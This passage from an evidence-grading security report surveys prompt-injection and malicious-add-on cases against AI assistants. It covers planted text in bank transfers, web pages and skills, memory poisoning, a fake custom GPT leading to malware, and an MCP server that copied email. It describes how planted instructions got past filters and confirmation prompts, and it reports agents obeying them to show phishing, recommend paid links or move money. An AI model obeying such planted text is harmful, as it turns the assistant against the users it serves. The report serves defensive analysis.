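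Microsoft acknowledged the risk and described the technique as social engineering, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn Microsoft Copilot Studio agents are being hijacked*. The headline overstates Datadog's evidence, which doesn't include an attack by criminals. Criminals and spies had used fake apps to get into people's email before CoPhish, which adds a more convincing place to put the login button. Datadog cites an early Amnesty International report on such attacks.

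### A two-cent bank transfer

Bunq, an online bank with more than 20 million customers, has an AI assistant in its app that answers customers' questions about their accounts. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe how their security company, Blue41, sent a €0.02 transfer with instructions planted in the description. Bunq runs the assistant itself, so it is not a third-party assistant, but the same attack would apply to any assistant that reads text from strangers.

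Nothing happened until the customer asked the assistant to show recent transactions. The assistant then retrieved the description with the other transactions and followed the instructions in it. In Blue41's demonstration, it displayed a phishing message that looked like a request from the bank to log in again. Such a message could mention the customer's real transactions, and because it appeared in the bank's own app, checking the sender's address would not help the customer detect it.

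Bunq's existing filters against prompt injection caught a crude attempt but missed a transfer description from Blue41 that resembled ordinary transaction data. Sending the attack to 10,000 customers would cost only €200, provided the attacker had their account numbers. A bank investigating such a campaign would have evidence to work from, though, because each transfer comes from a bank account that somebody had to open, and the description stays in the customer's records.

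In a controlled test on Bunq's assistant, the attack got as far as delivering the phishing message. This is level 3 evidence that an outsider could deliver the message, but no customer entered a password, so the test doesn't show how many would. Blue41 discussed several remedies with Bunq, including keeping unneeded transaction text away from the model and restricting links in its replies. Vissers and Van hamme don't say which ones the bank chose, but they report that the two companies tested the result together and that the attack no longer worked. Blue41 is a security vendor describing its own success, though it would be taking a considerable risk by inventing a flaw in a named client's product.

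### What became of the untested 2023 vectors

Tao and colleagues listed identity theft and account manipulation as two ways to misuse a user's login, but gave no example of either. There was already good evidence of the underlying danger when they posted their study. Rehberger's email demonstration was seven months old, and Salt had privately reported the login flaws it had found.

These cases support the 2023 vectors to different degrees, and usually with a different attacker or product:

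| 2023 vector | Level in 2023 | Closest later or overlooked case | What the case supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity theft | 1 | Chat with Code | Level 3 for an outsider acting in the user's name through an honest plugin |
| Account manipulation | 1 | Zapier's plugin; CoPhish | Level 3 for an outsider reading email; level 2 for a malicious developer obtaining access to it |
| Phishing | 2 | Bunq | Level 3 for an outsider using a company's own assistant |
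| Shared content tainting | 1 | Tenable's travel agent | A user can change a stored record; no harm shown to another user |
| Escape to host | 1 | Krut's custom GPT | Still level 1; Krut reached the cloud's internal services by another route |

In the 2023 tainting test, a user's changes did not reach other users. But a connected database normally has one copy that everyone shares, so if an agent lets a customer edit a general price list, the next customer will see the altered price. Tenable showed that an agent would make such an edit, which is the harder part, but the goal was a free trip for the attacker.

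None of these cases shows a malicious custom GPT using a login that a user had granted it. On this evidence, that exact attack remains at level 1, although the CoPhish agent did nearly the same thing on Microsoft's platform.

### Confirmation prompts and narrower permissions

The obvious defense against a confused deputy is to have it check with the user before acting. Its effectiveness depends first on who enforces the check. In Rehberger's demonstrations, the check was left to the model. It sometimes asked for permission, so he added a line to the planted text saying that permission was unnecessary, and the attack succeeded. OpenAI's store rule left the check to plugin developers, and the Chat with Code plugin reached the store without one.

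Zapier's fix was stronger because users had to log in to give their approval. Rehberger considers this login essential. If approval had only required opening a link in the chat, an attacker could have used planted text to make ChatGPT open it.

Even a properly enforced confirmation prompt relies on the user's judgement. In the CoPhish attack, the prompt is Microsoft's genuine consent page, which lists the requested permissions, and the attack succeeds when the user clicks "Accept". Datadog's test user was always going to accept, so the demonstration, like the one with the "Psychology" GPT, doesn't measure how often real users would refuse.

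Asking users to confirm actions would not stop some attacks. The attack on Bunq's assistant only required it to display text, so there was no action to confirm. In the PluginLab attack, the attacker asked for the code, so a confirmation prompt would have appeared in the attacker's own ChatGPT and would not have protected anyone.

Narrower permissions work even when the user isn't paying attention. In 2023, Tao and colleagues recommended letting users choose which actions a GPT could perform on their behalf in other applications. If Chat with Code had been able only to read repositories, a malicious page could not have made them public. It could still have stolen the code, because an assistant reads the reply to a forged request and can pass it on. Rehberger points out that the browser attack is different in this respect, since it usually matters only when the forged request changes something.

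This narrowing can be gradual, as it was with Microsoft's rules on consent. In July 2025, a new default stopped ordinary users from giving apps access to all their SharePoint and OneDrive files without an administrator's approval, but they could still grant access to their email, chats and calendars. Microsoft announced a second change for late October that would stop users from granting most of the remaining permissions, though they could still grant access to OneNote, its note-taking program. According to Datadog, the second change would largely block the version of CoPhish aimed at ordinary employees, for which the attacker also needs an account inside the company. It would not affect the version aimed at certain administrators, who can approve any permission for any app.

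Agents also tend to have broader permissions than their tasks require. Tenable's agent needed to edit bookings, but not to set their prices. A booking system that calculated the price itself would have prevented any financial loss from the customer's request. Zenity advises companies to list the exact email addresses that may trigger an agent. That is practical for an agent that serves a company's own staff, but a customer service agent has to accept mail from strangers. Companies could instead limit its access to the record of the customer it is dealing with, so a successful injection would expose at most one record.

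## Planted instructions found on the open web

In the attacks on Agentforce, Copilot and Bunq's assistant, researchers wrote the planted text themselves. Other people plant instructions too, and those on public web pages are the easiest to study because anyone can download and search the pages. Several teams reported such searches in 2026 and found thousands of instructions addressed to AI systems. Many came from people who were joking or who wanted AI systems to leave their content alone, and a small share were requests for money, secrets or the deletion of files.

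### A search of 1.2 billion addresses

Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They added results from Censys and Shodan, which scan the internet for connected machines.

To exclude quotations, two reviewers sorted the matches into groups and read the surrounding text and, where necessary, the page itself. They divided the matches between them and cross-checked 200 random entries from each share. The researchers accepted all matches in response headers, technical information a server sends ahead of a page, because such phrases have no ordinary use there. Only 43% of the Common Crawl matches were real instructions. Across all three sources, the researchers confirmed 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages.

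These pages come from a much smaller number of authors. They sit on 2,042 hosts (roughly, websites), and 54 templates account for 95% of the instructions. One template, which tells the model to repeat a fixed text forever, appeared on 1,018 hosts. A header called X-LLM appeared on 1,017, so these are probably the same sites, perhaps running the same software. In Common Crawl alone, instructions appeared on 285 of 24.8 million hosts, or about one in 87,000.

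About 70% of the instructions were in places that a browser doesn't display, such as headers, metadata and comments in the page's code. Others were in the page's text but made invisible, for example with white text on a white background, which brings the hidden share to 87%. Hiding an instruction is weak evidence of malice, though, because a note meant for machines doesn't need to be visible to readers.

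The true number is certainly higher, because the search would miss instructions in unfamiliar wording, in images, in most other languages and behind logins, as well as any that a site shows only to AI agents.

### What the instructions ask for

The table sorts the planted instructions by purpose and includes counts from Khodayari and colleagues where their categories match the table's. One instruction can have several purposes. The researchers could not determine the purpose of another 2,632 instructions.

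| Purpose | Typical request | Instructions found |
|---|---|---|
| Pranks and disruption | Print "cabbage" five million times | 8,469 |
| Protection of content | Do not train on this site | 4,093 |
| Detection of bots | Include a certain phrase in a job application | 3,096 |
| Promotion | Cite this site, or write only a positive review | 1,521 |
| Fraud | Approve a scam advertisement, or send a payment | No separate count |
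| Data theft | Reveal the system prompt or secret keys | 13 |
| Destruction | Delete files or a database | 157, including other planted commands |

Khodayari and colleagues classify requests for nonsense as offensive, but the motive is often defensive. One of their examples is a request for random numbers, followed by terms for anyone who trains a model on the site. Its author seems to want to spoil the data for AI companies, which is a nuisance to those companies but doesn't threaten people using an assistant.

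Google published a similar search, *AI threats in the wild*, in April 2026. It also used Common Crawl, matching phrases, having its Gemini model judge the intent of each match, and then having people review the results. The search found pranks that change an assistant's tone of voice and some requests meant to help, such as a site asking for AI summaries to include useful context. One site tried to deter AI agents by sending them to a page that never finishes loading.

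Google found few attempts to steal data, and the example it published was a website author's experiment. It concluded that attackers were not yet making significant use of the data-theft prompts that researchers published in 2025. The number of malicious instructions it found rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google didn't publish the counts, so the increase could be from 50 to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. Google also left out most social media, which it plans to study separately.

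### Promotion through an assistant's memory

In February 2026 Microsoft described companies that try to plant favourable statements about themselves in an assistant's memory. Their websites have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already typed in. The prompt contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves this, it may favour the company weeks later, when the user asks for advice on a purchase.

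In 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft found links containing 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. The links are generated with free tools, whose makers advertise them as a way to get cited more often in AI answers.

Unlike an instruction hidden in a web page, this request arrives as the user's own message, so training a model to distrust text from websites would do little against it. The user can see the request only by checking the link or reading what appears in the chat box.

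Microsoft established that companies made these attempts. It didn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the instruction, or whether any recommendation changed. Its post includes a fictional example of an executive who signs a bad contract on a poisoned assistant's advice. Microsoft also says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some of the behaviour people had reported.

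*Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) tested a different route into memory by having an agent read manipulated social media posts. The agent saved the false content in 91.1% of cases when researchers directed it to one such post and prompted it most strongly to save what it had read. The rate fell to 28.9% when the post was one among many ordinary ones, and it was zero without any prompting to save.

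### Fraud, theft and destruction

The clearest attack in these searches comes from *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), by Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks. The team studied telemetry, the data that a security company gathers through its products. In December 2025 it had reported a page that advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Its code contained 24 attempts to make an AI system approve the advertisement. Some were in text placed off the screen, and others used several languages, look-alike letters from other alphabets, or encoded text. Even if a filter caught most of them, one might still get through.

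The page targeted an automated ad checker, and shoppers were the ones who would lose money. The page was itself a scam, so there is little doubt about the motive, which makes it good level 4 evidence. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which this kind of attack worked against a deployed ad checker.

Unit 42 counted 22 techniques for hiding an instruction or getting a model to accept it, but most people who planted instructions used simple ones. Plain, visible text was the most common way to deliver an instruction (37.8%). Social engineering, such as pretending to be an administrator, made up 85.2% of the methods for getting a model to comply.

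Several pages contained instructions for the assistant to spend money. One instruction was to send $5,000 to a PayPal account, and others were to make a donation, buy a subscription or buy running shoes. According to the hidden text on the shoe page, a test would fail unless the assistant acted at once. That claim may have been a pretext, or the page may have been somebody's experiment.

The $5,000 request appeared again a month later in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, a list by Mayur Sewani of the security company Forcepoint. Sewani calls such instructions "actively weaponized" but identifies no victim, and some of the ten look harmless. One asks for a secret key but also tells the assistant not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a security puzzle. Another is in a comment labelled "AI funnies". Sewani suspects the label is a disguise,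 but it could be accurate. A third tells the assistant to credit a blog's author and to write the word "cows" repeatedly.

Sewani takes the repeated wording on different sites as a sign of organised tooling, but it can also come from people copying jokes and code snippets from each other. Khodayari and colleagues say that their data, which has 54 dominant templates, doesn't show coordination. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

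### Whether models obey them

Khodayari and colleagues tested 13 models on 100 of the pages, each with a different planted instruction. They asked each model to summarise four versions of every page, then read all 5,200 replies. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 replies (1.6%).

| Version of the page | Instruction followed | Model failed to give a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
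| Snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response, with headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Plain text was the riskiest version, probably because it removes the signs that a sentence was hidden, such as HTML that makes the text invisible. The HTML and full responses were also too long for some models, but this explains little of the difference, since the rate for HTML would be about 1.4% without the failed runs.

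Small models complied most often. On plain text, they did so in about 24 of 300 runs (8%). The two closed models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, complied in only five of 800 runs across all versions, and they flagged the planted instruction in about a quarter of their replies. In six cases, a model flagged the instruction but followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

Replying in German is harmless, so the 81 successes mostly show that a model can follow planted instructions. The trials had no tools, accounts or approval screens, and the researchers warn that complete agents could be more or less susceptible. An agent that can run commands or make payments has more ways to do damage, but its operator may have added protections that a bare model lacks.

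The plain-text figure may also be too low for instructions that reach a model. Converting a page to plain text discards the headers, so no model could obey an instruction that appeared only in them. If the 100 samples included any such instructions, they lowered the rate.

Planted text can also manipulate an agent without giving it a command. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) used planted posts about invented products to test agents that gather information from many web pages. When an agent came across the planted text, it mentioned a fake roadside assistance service in 66.7% to 100% of cases, depending on the system, and an unknown cryptocurrency in 0% to 30%. A search for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" would not find an ordinary-looking recommendation.

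### An attempt and a success

The $5,000 request works only if an assistant visits the page, receives the hidden text, obeys it, has access to a PayPal account, and gets past any request for the user's approval. A web crawl can confirm only that the text exists, and the trials measure how often a model obeys once it has the text. Proof that somebody lost money would have to come from the assistant's logs, PayPal or the victim.

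The searches therefore can't rule out financial losses either. Many of the instructions stay up for a long time, which gives even unreliable ones more chances to work. Of the affected pages that the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an instruction then. Criminals have profited by getting an assistant to treat someone else's text as an order, as in the theft from the trading bot Bankr, but none of these web searches found such a case.

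News reports often don't distinguish attempted attacks from successful ones. Freestone (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat*, wrote that Google and Forcepoint had reported attacks "now being executed against production AI systems". AI News said Google had warned that web pages were "actively hijacking enterprise AI agents", but Google had reported attempts of limited sophistication. AI Productivity described the scam advertisement as the first documented case of prompt injection defeating a commercial moderation system, although Unit 42 had said it knew of no such success.

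Secondary sources can also inflate figures. Microsoft reported 50 prompts from 31 companies, but OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an AI-generated summary, gives the figure as "over 50 companies".

The original reports contribute to the confusion, because readers may take "in the wild" to mean that an attack worked, not just that the text was on a real site. Unit 42 rates severity by what the instruction's writer seems to want, because it has limited information about which methods succeed. A one-sentence instruction for an AI to delete its database is therefore rated "critical", even if no assistant has ever obeyed it. Forcepoint and Palo Alto Networks recommend their own products in these reports. SecurityWeek was more careful and described what Google studied as injection "attempts".

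### What this means for third-party assistants

Most of the instructions found in these searches address any AI system that reads the page, or a broad type such as crawlers, search engines or recruitment software. Few name a product. Khodayari and colleagues found 19 instructions in headers named after ChatGPT, on three hosts, and 19 in headers named after OpenAI, also on three hosts. A custom GPT with web search can encounter the same pages as ordinary ChatGPT, and much of its resistance to planted instructions comes from OpenAI's model.

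Other developers make more of the technical choices themselves. The developer of an MCP server that fetches web pages may convert the pages to plain text to save space, which removes the clues that helped models in the trials. Someone who builds a chatbot for a website may pick a small model because it is cheap.

*When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) examines 17 ready-made add-ons that let website owners set up a chatbot on a commercial model. The add-ons appeared on more than 10,000 sites, and 125 of the 200 sites checked had a working chatbot. Fifteen of the add-ons can collect text from the owner's website for the chatbot to use, but they don't separate the owner's text from what strangers have written there. A shop's chatbot may therefore read customer reviews, including any instructions planted in them, along with the product descriptions. In a random sample of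 online shops, about 13% had already exposed their chatbots to text from outsiders.

Most of the add-ons also pass this text to the model without marking it as coming from a low-authority source, which undermines the model's training to prioritise instructions by the authority of their source. In controlled experiments, planted text got chatbots to perform unauthorised tasks, such as writing code, in 25% to 100% of cases when the add-on left the text unmarked, and in 0% to 25% when it marked the text. Strict instructions from the developer could prevent this, but gave limited protection against misuse of the chatbot's tools. The maker of the most widely used add-on fixed critical problems after the researchers reported them, but many other add-ons remained vulnerable.

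The 13% figure measures exposure, and Kaya and colleagues ran the attacks in their study themselves. To attack a shop's chatbot this way, an outsider would have to plant the text in a review or comment on the shop's site. Khodayari and colleagues found only 220 instructions in users' comments and posts in Common Crawl, or 1.8% of the total. Site operators had planted 80.6% of the instructions on their own pages.

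## Attacks by criminals with known victims

In late September 2026, the security company Huntress reported that criminals had used a custom GPT to infect people's computers. Criminals have also published harmful add-ons, including an MCP server that copied users' emails and hundreds of skills that led to malware. The malicious code in those add-ons is well documented, but there is much less evidence about who lost what.

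### A custom GPT named "Plus 5.6"

The attack began with a sponsored link that some people saw above the normal results when they searched Google for "chatgpt". The link led to a custom GPT called "Plus 5.6" on the real chatgpt.com. TechRadar's *Hackers host fake ChatGPT model on its official website* notes that the name sounds like one of OpenAI's own models. The page listed its maker as a "community builder", according to ETV Bharat's *Hackers Exploit ChatGPT Custom GPTs In ClickFix Malware Attacks* (2026), so a careful visitor could have noticed that it wasn't an OpenAI product.

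The GPT answered every message with a notice that ChatGPT's main site had limited availability, and linked to a "backup domain". The link opened a page on Google Sites, a free website builder. The page imitated the check that the internet company Cloudflare uses to tell people from bots. To pass the check, visitors supposedly had to copy a command and paste it into Windows.

Security researchers call this trick ClickFix. The attacker shows the victim a fake problem and a "fix" to carry out. The attacker doesn't need a flaw in Windows, and the attack often gets past security software because the victim runs the command, as Palmer explains in *Attackers Combine ChatGPT Feature Abuse With ClickFix to Deliver RAT* (2026).

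SC Media's *Malicious ChatGPT Custom GPTs lead to ClickFix attack* describes an eight-stage chain from the command to the final malware. The command installed a genuine, digitally signed Canon program and an altered copy of a file that the program loads, so the attackers' code could run inside Canon's software. The attackers had hidden more code in an audio file.

The chain ended with a remote access trojan (RAT), a program that gives an attacker control of a computer. The RAT could show the victim's screen, record through the camera and microphone, search files and install more malware. It also checked every 150 seconds that it was still set to start with Windows, and restored the setting if someone had deleted it. Huntress never found the address of the server that controlled the RAT, which makes it harder to find out what the attackers took.

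OpenAI removed the GPT on 25 September, after Huntress reported it. On 27 September the researchers found another GPT, also named "Plus 5.6", which delivered the same RAT through a signed program from a different company, Stardock. Two days later Help Net Security's *Malicious Custom GPT on chatgpt.com lures users into installing a RAT* (2026) reported that this GPT was still online but no longer led to the malware. SC Media wrote that both GPTs appeared to be down by that afternoon. The attackers' server already held another installer, so they may have been preparing more attacks.

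### Forty incidents, two of them traced to a GPT

Huntress said it had responded to at least 40 incidents stemming from the Google Sites domain and had confirmed that two of them came through a custom GPT. The others may have started with a link from somewhere else, since anyone with the address could open the fake check. Some may also have started with the GPT but left no record of it. Tracing an infection to a GPT requires something like the victim's browsing history.

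Several news reports blurred this distinction. ETV Bharat's summary says that attackers used fake custom GPTs to infect at least 40 victims, but the article later gives the figure as two. Palmer reports at least 40 infections related to the campaign and omits the figure of two. Keverenge (2026), in *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people*, reports both figures separately.

Some of the 40 incidents may also not have been infections, because a security team can stop an attack before the malware runs. But TechRadar reports that in most of the cases Huntress investigated, the RAT downloaded and ran further malware.

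Neither figure is an estimate of the total, because Huntress mainly sees what happens on its customers' computers, whereas the advertisement could reach anyone who searched for ChatGPT. At least two cases came through a GPT, and the true number could be much higher.

The case still reaches level 5 because real attackers published the GPT, Huntress traced two intrusions to it, and control of a computer is at least as serious as control of an account. Public reports don't cover what the two victims lost after the intrusions.

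### What "Plus 5.6" validates

Tao and colleagues showed in 2023 that a GPT could present a phishing link chosen by its developer, and Antebi and colleagues warned of the same danger in January 2024. Shen and colleagues' survey found GPTs that advertised a phishing site, but no victims. "Plus 5.6" shows that people follow such links and come to harm, which confirms the risk that a malicious developer will exploit the platform's reputation for phishing.

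The case isn't evidence of real-world prompt injection, because the GPT worked as its developer had configured it. It isn't evidence of theft through an action either, because the attackers didn't need access to the conversation or to any account connected to ChatGPT. The damage happened on the victim's computer after the victim had left the site. Someone who opened "Plus 5.6", typed a private question and closed the page may have lost nothing.

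The attack hardly used the language model. A fixed page with the same notice could have worked too, and criminals have run similar campaigns with fixed pages. Huntress' *The AI Attack Surface* describes one from July 2026 that hit more than 29 organisations. People who searched Bing for Claude's desktop app found a fake download page on the real claude.ai. The attackers had published it as an Artifact, a small page or app that a user makes with Claude and can share by link. Anthropic removed the page, but the site it had sent people to was still involved in incidents through August.

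In other campaigns, attackers shared ordinary conversations. In December 2025, a Mac user who searched for ways to free up disk space found ChatGPT and Grok conversations that recommended harmful commands. The attackers had steered the assistants into giving this advice, then published the conversations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse Shared Content for ChatGPT Phishing Campaign* describes a shared ChatGPT page that sent visitors to a fake desktop app. Most scanning tools treated the page as safe because of its address.

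None of these pages is a third-party assistant, but they suggest that the "Plus 5.6" attackers mainly wanted to use ChatGPT's web address. A custom GPT may have been a more convincing disguise than a shared page, since people looking for ChatGPT expect a box to type in. Attackers won't be able to use custom GPTs once they are retired, but they can still use shared pages for as long as AI companies host them at the same address as the assistant.

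Store review might have stopped this attack, because few honest developers would give their GPT a name that sounds like a new OpenAI model and have it answer every question with the same outage notice. Google could also have refused the advertisement, although its link led to the real ChatGPT site.

### An email add-on that copied the mail

Companies use Postmark to send email, such as invoices and password resets, from their own software. Its official MCP server lets AI assistants send email through the service. In 2025 a software engineer unconnected with Postmark published a copy of the server under the same name, postmark-mcp, on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. The early versions worked as promised. Version 1.0.16, which appeared on 17 September 2025 according to The Hacker News' *First Malicious MCP Server Found* (2025), contained one new line of code that added the engineer's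 address as a hidden recipient of every email.

The security company Koi discovered this because its software flagged a suspicious change in the package's behaviour. Its researchers then read the code and found the line. The engineer did not answer their request for an explanation and deleted the package from npm. Postmark said that the package was not its own and that its services were unaffected, according to Paubox, which sells secure email services.

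Deleting the package did not disable the copies people had already installed. Users of postmark-mcp had to find out about the problem and uninstall it themselves, and until they did, it would keep copying their emails. By contrast, a custom GPT stops working for everyone when OpenAI removes it.

The change seems much more likely to have been theft than an accident, though the line of code alone doesn't prove it. The engineer had published the package under an official product's name and, when asked, deleted it without explanation. An accident is still possible, because programmers who test email software sometimes send copies to themselves, and this one could have forgotten to remove the line.

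Koi admits that its figures for the damage are guesses. It reported 1,500 downloads a week and assumed that 20% were in active use, which would be about 300 organisations. If each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, the engineer would have received 3,000 to 15,000 emails daily. Later in the report, however, Koi describes all 1,500 weekly downloads as compromised.

ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*, an alert from Thailand's computer emergency team, says the package was downloaded more than 1,643 times before its removal. If that is the total for all versions, Koi's weekly figure can't have been typical for long. Either number could include repeat downloads, automated downloads, and downloads of earlier versions that copied nothing. The malicious version had been public for less than two weeks when it was reported.

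Koi names no organisation that lost emails, so the solid evidence is at level 4. There was very likely a real victim, though, because the theft required no further mistake from the user after installation. The first email that anyone sent through version 1.0.16 would also have gone to the engineer.

This attack sent the stolen data to the attacker, a step missing from the Purdue test of data theft, in which a GPT copied a user's text into a file that its developer probably couldn't open. The Purdue GPT followed an instruction to copy the text, whereas the postmark-mcp server's own code added the hidden recipient after the assistant had passed it the email, so the model had no opportunity to refuse. Asking the user to approve each email would not have helped either, because the approval screen would show the email as the assistant had written it, without the extra address.

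### Skills that required malware

OpenClaw is an AI agent that people can run on their own computers, where it may have broad access to files and programs. ClawHub is its marketplace for skills.

Malicious skills began to attract attention at the end of January 2026. OpenSourceMalware's *Clawdbot skills ganked your crypto*, whose title uses an earlier name for the agent, describes skills presented as tools for trading cryptocurrency. Each had 500 to 700 lines of documentation, with prominent warnings that the skill would work only with a program called "AuthTool", which was malware. One of these skills, bybit-agent, appeared on 29 January.

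In the first three days of February, the researcher Paul McCarty identified 386 malicious skills, according to Paubox's *Malicious crypto skills compromise OpenClaw AI assistant users*. The skills all used the same servers to control the malware. McCarty contacted the OpenClaw team several times.

Koi's *ClawHavoc* says the company found the same problem after an OpenClaw bot, which its researcher Oren Yomtov was using as a research assistant, asked who was checking the skills it installed. The report is written in the bot's voice, so this part may be partly dramatized. Yomtov and the bot then audited every skill on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of which seemed to belong to a single campaign. McCarty's list probably overlaps with Koi's, so adding the totals would count some skills twice.

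Most of the skills in this campaign used a version of ClickFix. A section headed "Prerequisites" instructed the user to install something before using the skill. On Windows it was a program in a password-protected archive, which automated scanners can't open. On a Mac it was a script that, when pasted into the command line, installed Atomic Stealer, a program that steals saved passwords, browser data and the contents of cryptocurrency wallets. Criminals can rent Atomic Stealer for $500 to $1,000 a month.

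The attackers chose names that people were likely to search for or mistype. Koi found 111 skills for cryptocurrency, 57 for YouTube, and 29 whose names were variations on ClawHub's own installation tool.

In a few skills, the attackers hid the attack in code that otherwise worked. Two skills for Polymarket, a betting site, searched its markets, but each search also gave the attackers remote access to the user's computer. A weather skill sent the agent's configuration file, which can contain secret keys, to an outside address. In these cases, the victim did not have to install anything beyond the skill itself.

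### Victims and removals on ClawHub

Paubox reported nearly 7,000 downloads of one uploader's skills, which is the best available sign of how far the malicious skills spread. Some of those downloads may have been by researchers, and some users may have downloaded several skills. Downloading a skill that used fake prerequisites also wasn't enough to cause an infection, because somebody or something still had to install the malware.

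Koi identified no victims, so the campaign is at level 4 on this evidence. It would be surprising if nobody had lost anything, given the number of downloads and that the malware worked. But the number of victims can't be inferred from the number of skills, since a campaign with 335 skills could have had thousands of victims or only a few.

Koi sent its list to ClawHub for removal. Unit 42 reports that the skills from the early campaigns are now gone or marked as malicious. ClawHub also started screening skills with VirusTotal and its own scanner, ClawScan.

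These checks did not stop every attack. Between February and May, Unit 42 found five more malicious skills that users could still download. Two of them, published on 17 May for users of the financial charting site TradingView, had the same kind of fake prerequisite as the February skills. One had passed ClawHub's automated checks. Another of the five, omnicogg, began with a malicious command followed by 22 MB of meaningless characters, which made the file too large for many scanners. The security company JFrog had described it publicly in March, but it was still available in mid-May. After Unit 42 reported the five skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts behind them.

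Koi and Unit 42 are not fully independent of each other, because Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, now lists a Koi product as its own. Both also have an interest in selling protection. But Unit 42 reports that Trend Micro, a competitor, separately confirmed that skills on ClawHub distributed Atomic Stealer. OpenClaw's removals also support the findings.

### Skills that put the agent to work for someone else

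The last two of Unit 42's five skills did not install malware. They made money for their operators by giving instructions to the agent.

The money-radar skill offered advice on banks, brokers, cryptocurrency exchanges and money-transfer services to users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Before answering any financial question, the agent had to fetch a list of about 60 products from the operator's website. It was told to always use the links in that list, which credited the operator for referrals. The operator could edit the list at any time to change the advice given by agents that already had the skill. Referral links are common and often harmless, but here the user would mistake a paid recommendation for the agent's own judgement. Unit 42 doesn't show that any user lost money.

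The other skill, letssendit, had agents pool cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet to launch a new token. The operator bought tokens at the lowest price before distributing any to the agents. The token then went on sale to the public. Outsiders could mistake the agents' activity for demand from real people, and the operator could sell at a profit. Unit 42 refers to several confirmed launches but doesn't report how much anyone lost. Some of the agents' owners may have known they were joining a speculative scheme, so the later buyers may be the clearest victims.

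Both skills are at level 4. They are more specific to AI agents than the fake prerequisites, because the scheme worked only if the agent followed the operator's instructions when it gave advice or moved money. But the owner had installed the skill, which gave the agent some reason to treat it as legitimate, so this was not prompt injection by an outsider.

The fake prerequisites are harder to classify because reports differ on who installs the malware. In Koi's account, the user reads the instructions and installs it, as in the "Plus 5.6" attack. Unit 42 describes agents that read the instructions and run the command themselves. Both can happen. An agent that refuses to run unknown installers would protect its owner in the case Unit 42 describes, but it could at most warn an owner who installs the malware personally.

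### When to attribute harm to an assistant

Many crimes reported as AI attacks involve only an AI product's name. Microsoft's *AI brands as bait* (2026) describes emails with ChatGPT's name and logo that asked people to update their payment details within seven days or lose their paid plan. A button in the email led to a phishing site. No assistant took part, and the criminals could have run the same fraud with a bank's logo. Similarly, a thief who logs in to someone's ChatGPT account with a stolen password may read years of private conversations, but this is account theft and doesn't show that any assistant misbehaved.

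The security company Sophos tagged 86 of its customers' cases as involving AI in the year to June 2026. When its analysts reviewed each one, they confirmed only 34 as real hostile activity involving AI, according to Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware*. They also found four more cases by other means, including one with a RAT that an attacker had built using an AI coding agent. Sophos' category is therefore much broader than attacks through third-party assistants.

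An investigator should attribute a loss to an assistant only if they can trace that particular victim's loss through it. Only two of Huntress's 40 incidents count here, because belonging to the same campaign is not enough. The investigator can then ask whether the assistant or add-on supplied a trusted page, ran malicious code, or followed instructions it should have refused, which is the only one of these that is a failure of the model.

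The "Plus 5.6" attackers could probably have used a shared page instead of a custom GPT, so we can learn little from the case about the dangers specific to custom GPTs. But an incident should count even if the attack would have worked without the assistant. Criminals can nearly always find a substitute for one of their tools, and the two people who reached the malware through a GPT were still harmed.

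The table applies these tests to the cases above, along with the theft from the trading bot Bankr and the attacks on Langflow, the tool for building AI applications.

| Case | What the assistant or add-on contributed | Evidence of loss | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Plus 5.6" | A trusted address and a link to the fake check | Two incidents traced to a GPT | 5 |
| postmark-mcp | Code that copied emails | Downloads, but no named victim | 4, very probably 5 |
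| ClawHub's fake prerequisites | Instructions to install malware | Downloads, but no count of victims | 4, probably 5 |
| Polymarket and weather skills | Code that gave attackers access or sent them data | None reported | 4 |
| money-radar | An agent that followed instructions to recommend paid links | None reported | 4 |
| letssendit | Agents that followed instructions to pool money | Token launches, but no measured loss | 4 |
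| Bankr | A bot that obeyed text from another assistant | At least $170,000 | 5 |
| Claude download page | None; the page was not an assistant | More than 29 organisations affected | Not graded |
| Langflow | None; attackers used an ordinary software flaw | Stolen keys and passwords | Not graded |

Bankr is the only case in the table where injected instructions led to a confirmed loss. It is level 5 evidence that injection can be profitable. However, Bankr is a specialised trading bot, so the theft doesn't show that anyone has robbed a custom GPT's users in the same way.

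Some of the uncertain grades could still change. An organisation that used postmark-mcp can search its email logs for hidden copies sent to the engineer's address, as Koi advised, and one confirmed match would move the case to level 5. Confirming a theft through the ClawHub skills would be harder, because someone whose cryptocurrency disappeared would need to find the malware on their computer and connect it to a skill that ClawHub may have deleted months ago.
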